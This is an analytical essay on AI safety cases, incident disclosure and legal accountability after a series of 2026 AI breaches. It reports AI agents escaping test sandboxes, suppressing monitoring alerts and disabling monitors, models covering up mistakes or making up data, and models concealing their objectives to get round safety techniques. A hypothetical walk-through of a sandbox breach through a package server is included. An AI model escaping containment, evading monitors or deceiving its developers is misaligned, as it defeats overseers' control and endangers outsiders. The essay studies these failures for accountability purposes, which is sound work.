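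Ratiu and colleagues also suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious loss occurs and none of the lower-level indicators gave a warning, the developer chose too few indicators or the wrong ones. By this standard, an intrusion that a developer's routine monitoring misses for three months is evidence of a problem with the monitoring as well as the model.

The threshold can be above zero. Koopman and Kane describe a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that meets that rate exactly has a 39% chance of at least one incident in its first 50 million kilometres, so one incident is no reason to abandon the claim. The chance of three or more over that distance is only 1.4%, so a company with three incidents should not call them bad luck.

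### An isolated sandbox

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to measure how well a new model can hack with its refusals switched off. The safety case concludes that the test will not harm outsiders. One of its premises is "the test sandbox is isolated", meaning no program inside the sandbox can exchange data with the public internet. The evidence for this premise is a review of the firewall rules and a two-day attempt by staff to break out of it. The indicator is the number of outside connections logged by a recorder the model cannot alter, and the threshold is zero.

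In the third week, the recorder logs 40 connections that the model made through a server supplying software packages. Nobody outside reports any damage.

| Part of the safety case | After the breach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is isolated | False | The indicator crossed its threshold |
| Staff tried to get out and failed | True, but weaker evidence | They did not try the package server |
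| The scores measure the model's own skill | Unsupported | The model could have looked up answers |
| Earlier tests in this sandbox harmed nobody | Unsupported | Staff have not yet searched the old records |
| Monitors alert staff within ten minutes of an escape | Open | It depends on when the alert came |
| The test will not harm outsiders | Unsupported | It relied on isolation |
| The released product refuses hacking requests | Unaffected | It relies on different tests |

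The developer should stop the test, because it no longer has a good argument that the test is safe. Ratiu and colleagues would then expect the developer to find the root cause and update the safety case, the way it runs its tests, and the system itself. Blocking the package server would close one route. A better revision would add a second, independent barrier and predict that outside hackers will fail to get past both barriers in two weeks. Because that prediction could turn out to be wrong, it would be informative if it came true.

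The developer could instead notice that the 40 connections were harmless and redefine "isolated" as "makes no harmful connections". The claim would then fit the record, but only because the developer rewrote it after seeing the record.

### Questions for the four defences

When a developer uses the interpretive defence, outsiders should ask whether it stated the exclusion before the accident, when people could still have taken precautions. OpenAI could fairly say that its system card described Sol with its safeguards on. Anthropic's February risk report did not exclude contractors' platforms, and Anthropic corrected it. The developer should also have data on how often the excluded conditions occur. In an article on Koopman's blog, Koopman, Kane and Black criticise safety arguments that dismiss a fault as "unrealistic" without such data.

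The relevance defence depends on whether the assumption that failed also supports other assessments. In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reports that some people at OpenAI consider the Hugging Face breach a one-off, partly because it involved unusual testing and an unreleased model. The breach did differ in those ways, but the assumption that failed was that a sandbox would keep a model off the internet, and OpenAI was still relying on it in September, when another agent escaped. A developer can make this defence convincing by listing the assumptions that failed and showing which of its other assessments don't depend on them.

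The compliance defence depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the rule-breaking. A developer clearly foresaw it if it had built a safeguard against that behaviour, as OpenAI had for suicidal users of ChatGPT. Lapses by employees can be predictable too. In a paper summarised on the same blog, Koopman and Beth Osyk argue that supervising a self-driving test car can become harder as the car improves. Suppose that a car makes a dangerous mistake every ten hours and its supervisor misses one in 100. One mistake gets through every 1,000 hours. If the car improves to one mistake every 100 hours, but the supervisor gets bored and misses one in ten, one mistake still gets through every 1,000 hours. A company that blames the supervisor for such a lapse should have expected the supervisor to get bored.

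A developer that uses the redemption defence needs to show that someone independent has tested the fix on new cases. Koopman and his co-authors warn that a system can learn to beat a fixed test, or pass by luck. A car might avoid a pedestrian only because its software happened to choose a different path. Testers should therefore vary everything that might matter, not just repeat the original accident. Such testing needn't be expensive. Reuters reporters tested xAI's repair of Grok with photos of themselves, and the repair failed in most of their attempts.

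### Safeguards that "would have caught" the incident

After an incident, a developer may report that its improved safeguards would have caught it, as OpenAI did after the July breach. If engineers used records of the incident to adjust a safeguard, its performance on incidents they haven't seen is a better test.

Even without any adjustment, one success is weak evidence. At 95% confidence, catching one incident out of one is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%. Catching ten new incidents out of ten would put the rate above 74%. To make such a claim convincing, a developer could stop changing the safeguard, ask outsiders to stage different kinds of escapes, and mix the records of those escapes with ordinary ones. It should then publish how many escapes the safeguard missed and how many false alarms it raised, because a safeguard that flagged everything would also have caught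 the incident.

A safeguard that blocks a step in a replay of old records may not stop a live agent, which would probably try something else, as OpenAI's agent did on 20 September when its first attempts timed out. People and machines also have to act on any alert the safeguard raises, and in that incident the automatic "kill switch" failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

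### Counts without a denominator

On 26 September 2026, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to avoid a monitor. Most were not known to have caused real harm.

This count cannot be turned into a rate. It combines successful attempts with failed ones, and real use with tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The number of runs is also unclear. Mills's sources said companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be one in ten for 300,000 runs, but one in 1,000 for 30 million.

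A short list of incidents does not show that misbehaviour is rare, just as tens of thousands of investigations do not show that it is common. Mother Jones reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior", such as models covering up mistakes or making up data. Because the company selected these examples, they can show what kinds of misbehaviour occur but not how often.

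Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task without escaping. If one ordinary task in 100 were also impossible to complete without escaping, and the model behaved the same way, it would try to escape 150 times in a million ordinary tasks. The one-in-100 figure is hypothetical, because nobody outside the company knows how common such tasks are.

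*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) requires an indicator to specify an exposure as its denominator, either a length of time or a number of events. For sandbox escapes, a sensible exposure would be the number of runs in which the model had tools that might let it escape. A developer with too many runs to examine could review a random sample carefully. If it found 20 escape attempts in 10,000 sampled runs, the true rate would probably be between 0.12% and 0.31%. The developer would still need to report successful escapes separately and estimate how many attempts its reviewers missed.

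### Whether safety cases work

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge this and note that such evidence is hard to produce, because serious accidents are rare and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other things at the same time. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many write them for a living, so their opinion is weak evidence. Attempts to measure confidence in a safety case have also had problems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 proposed methods, all of which could produce implausible results.

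Critics argue that safety cases may do harm by giving false assurance. A team trying to show that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that the human judgement involved is "prone to confirmation bias". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, has argued that safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" at AI companies, and that the companies should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence is part of a proper safety case. This defends the method well, but it is a weaker defence of the documents AI developers write shortly before a release.

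Defeaters are meant to counteract this bias, but developers can also choose easy ones. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the argument. The outsiders' objections would be most useful if the developer published them, along with its replies, before anything went wrong. After an incident, readers could check whether someone had raised the problem and, if so, why the developer had dismissed it.

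## What pushes developers to admit, delay or deny

A developer that discovers a failure can announce it, wait, or dispute that anything failed. If it cared only about money, it would announce the failure when

cost of admitting < chance of exposure × cost of exposed concealment

If a developer would lose $10 million by admitting a problem and $50 million if caught concealing it, admitting it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Nobody at a real company knows these figures, and many employees have better motives than money. But each of the pressures below changes the cost of admitting, the cost of getting caught or the chance of getting caught.

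### Deadlines for reporting

California, New York and the European Union have all written reporting deadlines for developers of frontier models.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | In force in December 2026? | Failures in internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 | Covered, but most categories require injury or catastrophe |
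| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | Unclear for a model that the developer never releases in Europe |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 covers stolen model weights or loss of control if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach appears to meet none of these conditions. A developer could dispute almost every part of the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside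 a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger that revealed.

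A broader definition would matter in cases like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days after discovering the intrusion, twice as long as a 15-day deadline like California's would have allowed. But California's deadline probably never applied, because nobody was hurt.

The European code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is the closest of these rules to the practice of recording defeaters, because a developer must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its argument for accepting a risk no longer holds. A serious incident or near miss can provide those grounds. The updated report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

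Illinois's approach relies on outside audits. Before anything goes wrong, an auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, whereas an incident report comes only afterward. The audit would be less useful if the developer chose the auditor and decided which records to show.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

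This exemption favours prompt correction. Anthropic's February risk report listed classifiers and vetting that did not cover tens of thousands of contractors. If the company reasonably believed the list was complete, the exemption should protect the original statement. It would not protect Anthropic if the company had found the gap and then repeated the claim.

The ban also gives developers a reason to be vague. Prosecutors can check whether a model lied on fewer than half of a test's questions, as xAI's old framework required, but they would struggle to prove that a risk was not "acceptable". xAI may have had other reasons for removing its numerical limits in June, but the change left fewer statements that anyone could prove false.

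California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. No authority appears to have penalised a developer under any of these laws over the 2026 breaches.

### California's case against OpenAI

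California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

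American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements as evidence against it, but they treat repairs differently. In California, a plaintiff usually can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. That protection doesn't cover everything the company writes about why it needed the repair. A company's lawyer may therefore support fixing a sandbox but oppose publishing a post about what was wrong with it.

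According to the Associated Press, Bonta's case against OpenAI cites the company's own October disclosure about suppressed alerts and its research report a month later, which found more capable models harder to supervise. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports both the lawsuit and OpenAI's description of the breach as a "warning shot". That description is a smaller admission than it seems, because a company can learn from an event it could not have foreseen. OpenAI's account of 27 June is far more damaging, because staff understood what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

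The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This is nearly the opposite of its relevance defence in August, when it called the breach an "outlier scenario". If every major developer has the problem, an escape is easier to foresee. OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is more persuasive, because California has not brought a similar case against Google, which disclosed much less.

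The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. If it counted misleading assurances to a million customers as one violation per customer, each would owe $2.5 billion. The claim about misleading the public could therefore matter much more financially than the number of escapes. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

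### Warnings as evidence

Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups filed a broader case in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. It cites the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, the false tip to Philadelphia police, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and a model that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

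Groups suing AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, want to block development of the companies' models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems, and cite statements by the chief executives as evidence. In 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes.

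Such remarks are good evidence that executives took the general danger seriously, but they do little to show that anyone knew a particular test had an open connection. California's unfair competition law also requires the groups, as private plaintiffs, to have lost money or property through the conduct they complain about, a requirement the attorney general does not face.

If courts do give these warnings much weight, executives may become more careful about what they say, but they also have reasons to keep warning people. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, describes how the warnings helped the two companies present themselves as cautious leaders while they prepared to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Executives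 can gain a reputation for candour by warning about future models without explaining why a current one got out.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was already preparing for a stock-market listing when it disclosed its first three breaches on 30 July. It had sent a confidential draft of its share prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026).

American securities law makes it legally risky for a company to hide a serious problem before selling shares. If the prospectus contains a materially false statement, or leaves out a fact that investors need to avoid being misled, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company also risks being sued if it describes a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, which had warned investors about possible privacy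 failures without revealing that it had found one in Google+.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, made public on 26 October, cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of its more than 250 pages to risks, or about 15% at most.

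Several of these warnings bear on Anthropic's safety arguments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk low largely because it thought its models lacked strong covert abilities. The two documents can both be accurate, since the risk report describes current models and the prospectus describes what may happen. But the prospectus gives investors more reason to doubt that the risk will stay low than the rating alone does.

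Each document also gives Anthropic a different incentive. In a risk report, it has to argue that the danger is low enough to continue. In a prospectus, it benefits from listing every danger it can think of, because investors can't easily complain about a loss they were warned of. The prospectus therefore mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but listing a danger doesn't show how likely it is. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors it can't guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict, a statement that can hardly turn out to be false.

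Securities law is designed to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. Under that law, an incident's importance also depends on whether it matters to investors. Google's three intrusions may have mattered a great deal to the victims, but they were unlikely to affect the value of a company as large as Alphabet, so investors' interests gave the company little reason to disclose them.

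Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. Investors might have paid more if there had been no breaches, but disclosing them didn't prevent a successful sale. This is some evidence against the fear that candour will ruin a company commercially.

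The listing also makes concealing problems in future a greater financial risk. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion. A 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $15 billion, 15,000 times California's maximum fine for a single false statement. The risk of such a loss encourages accurate disclosure, but it could also make executives reluctant to publish bad news that the law doesn't require them to reveal.

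### Investigators with and without legal powers

Developers are more likely to admit a failure if they expect investigators to find it anyway. The investigators of the 2026 breaches differed greatly in their powers.

| Investigator | Who decides what to investigate | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | No |
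| Greg Casar, acting as one member of Congress | Casar | No |
| California's attorney general | The attorney general | Yes, by subpoena |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC | Yes, by subpoena or a similar demand |
| National Transportation Safety Board, for transport accidents | The board | Yes, by subpoena, and it can inspect and test the equipment |

Investigators invited by the developer can start quickly and may get help from staff who want to understand the failure. METR and Redwood's findings about the agents' motives were more informative than anything a year of litigation against OpenAI is likely to reveal. But the developer can exclude topics from the investigation, as OpenAI excluded its safeguards and the effects of training. It can also decline to invite anyone, as Google and Meta apparently did.

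Legal powers don't produce evidence immediately. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena that autumn. In his complaint, he describes OpenAI's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted messages to other organisations. OpenAI says it engaged constructively. If the company has withheld evidence it must provide, a judge can order it to comply, an order METR could never seek.

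The FTC's wider investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The agency polices deceptive and unfair business practices, and has the power to compare what several companies told the public with what their staff knew. By the start of December, it had not announced any findings about the breaches.

The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a model for combining legal powers with technical expertise. It can require companies to hand over evidence, and it invites manufacturers and operators to contribute specialists, but it excludes anyone representing insurers or people claiming damages. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. Other agencies decide whether to impose those changes, so the board's investigators don't have to defend rules they wrote themselves.

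An AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would need to work faster. The NTSB allowed at least a year for its Waymo school bus inquiry, and an AI developer might replace its model twice in that time. The AI body would also need people who understand how developers train and test their models, but many of these people now work for the developers or depend on their cooperation. It could publish early findings, as the NTSB does. It could also require companies to preserve the model as well as the logs, so that investigators could run the model, which METR and Redwood could not do.

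### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei proposed in September that developers should accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to this. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside OpenAI on 27 June might have learned about the agents' activity in time to stop the test. Whether that would have helped depends on the evaluator's terms, because one who needs the company's permission to tell anyone about an alert is only slightly more useful than another employee.

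On 29 September, six companies also signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and a company that broke it would risk embarrassment. But if a company publicly promised an audit and then did not have one, the FTC might have grounds to allege deception.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that AI companies have also discussed auditing each other. Rivals have the expertise to do this and some incentive to find faults. But Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses". Because bad publicity would hurt them all, companies may prefer to deal privately with any faults they find.

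The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation currently depends on developers to submit models voluntarily for testing. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI risks to humanity as a "HOAX", so companies have little reason to expect compulsory federal testing soon.

### Safety staff who leave

Employees can make concealment harder because they know what the company left out. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years at the company. In his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down.

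Robinson's complaint is mainly about safety culture. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The July breach is a good example, because too little protection was left once the sandbox had failed and staff had misjudged an alert. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", and that agreement from inside the company makes it hard to dismiss Robinson as a disgruntled former employee.

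Robinson doesn't think better procedures would be enough for much more capable systems. He regards alignment as an unsolved scientific problem, so before anyone builds those systems, he wants researchers to find out how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching. thezvi agrees, but thinks even Robinson underestimates the danger.

The departures also raised the question of how much a developer should learn by releasing products and watching what happens. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets helping to popularise this approach, known as iterative deployment. He still accepts that companies must learn some things from experience, but objects to releasing products with flaws they already know about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a "massive success", and that it was also how people would learn whether further scaling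 was too dangerous. Brundage's distinction is useful for judging the redemption defence, because a company that says an incident taught it something should be able to show that it did not already know it.

Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September and called for a pause in development, had more effect on public debate. Within days, Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, but neither promised to stop. The companies saw Coxon's warning as a chance to highlight their own safety work, according to the Associated Press.

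OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the week Robinson resigned. thezvi writes that the company felt forced to dismiss them, but still sees the dismissals as a sign of cultural problems. The dismissals alone don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising safety concerns, though they may discourage other employees from speaking up if they can't tell what the researchers did wrong.

SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on it. It doesn't give them the same protection if they publish an essay in a newspaper. An employee whose concern falls outside the law's definitions, as most of the 2026 breaches probably did, may have to choose between staying silent and resigning. Resignations inform the public, but the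 company then loses some of the people most likely to notice the next false claim.

### Competition

Admitting a failure can oblige a developer to stop work while its rivals continue. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that its business depends on using Claude to develop later models faster, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. thezvi also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A company in that position has a strong reason to interpret a threshold so that an incident falls just below it.

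Past promises can also become a competitive disadvantage. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic", declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint, the signatories included two Nobel laureates, a co-founder of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a former xAI executive who had blamed a colleague for changing Grok's instructions. They criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. Nobody could accuse xAI of breaking such a promise because it had never made one. Anthropic separately warned investors that its safety positions could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

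Competition sometimes encourages disclosure. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted the search that uncovered the breaches in Irregular's tests. Once Irregular and four developers knew about related incidents, each had to consider that another might disclose them. A developer can also use a detailed report to show customers that it understands the problem better than a silent rival.

### Does punishing disclosure teach silence?

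OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders study the breach. California then sued the company, partly on the basis of those disclosures. Other developers' lawyers might reasonably advise publishing less. If companies follow that advice, a lawsuit meant to make AI safer could deprive others of the information they need to prevent the next breach. METR and Redwood had a similar worry when they decided how to present their findings.

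But companies choose what to disclose voluntarily, so rewarding disclosure can mean rewarding a company for choosing facts that favor it. In his September letter, Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't told him whether anyone had warned it of such an incident, or who was responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs. The answers would help show whether Anthropic could have prevented the breaches. Bonta makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which he says refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If a regulator agreed never to act on published admissions, it would have no way to obtain the facts that companies left out.

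Making the initial report compulsory and limiting what others can do with it would be better. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which makes it less risky to tell the state. American aviation has gone further. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. In lawsuits for damages, nobody can use the NTSB's reports on the probable cause of an accident as evidence.

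Even with these protections, an airline can lose a lawsuit over a crash, because plaintiffs can use the underlying facts and call their own experts. The same arrangement for AI would have let OpenAI explain the June decision to investigators without giving Bonta a ready-made argument, and he could still have questioned the staff who made the decision. A developer that hid an incident would get no protection and would face a separate penalty for hiding it.
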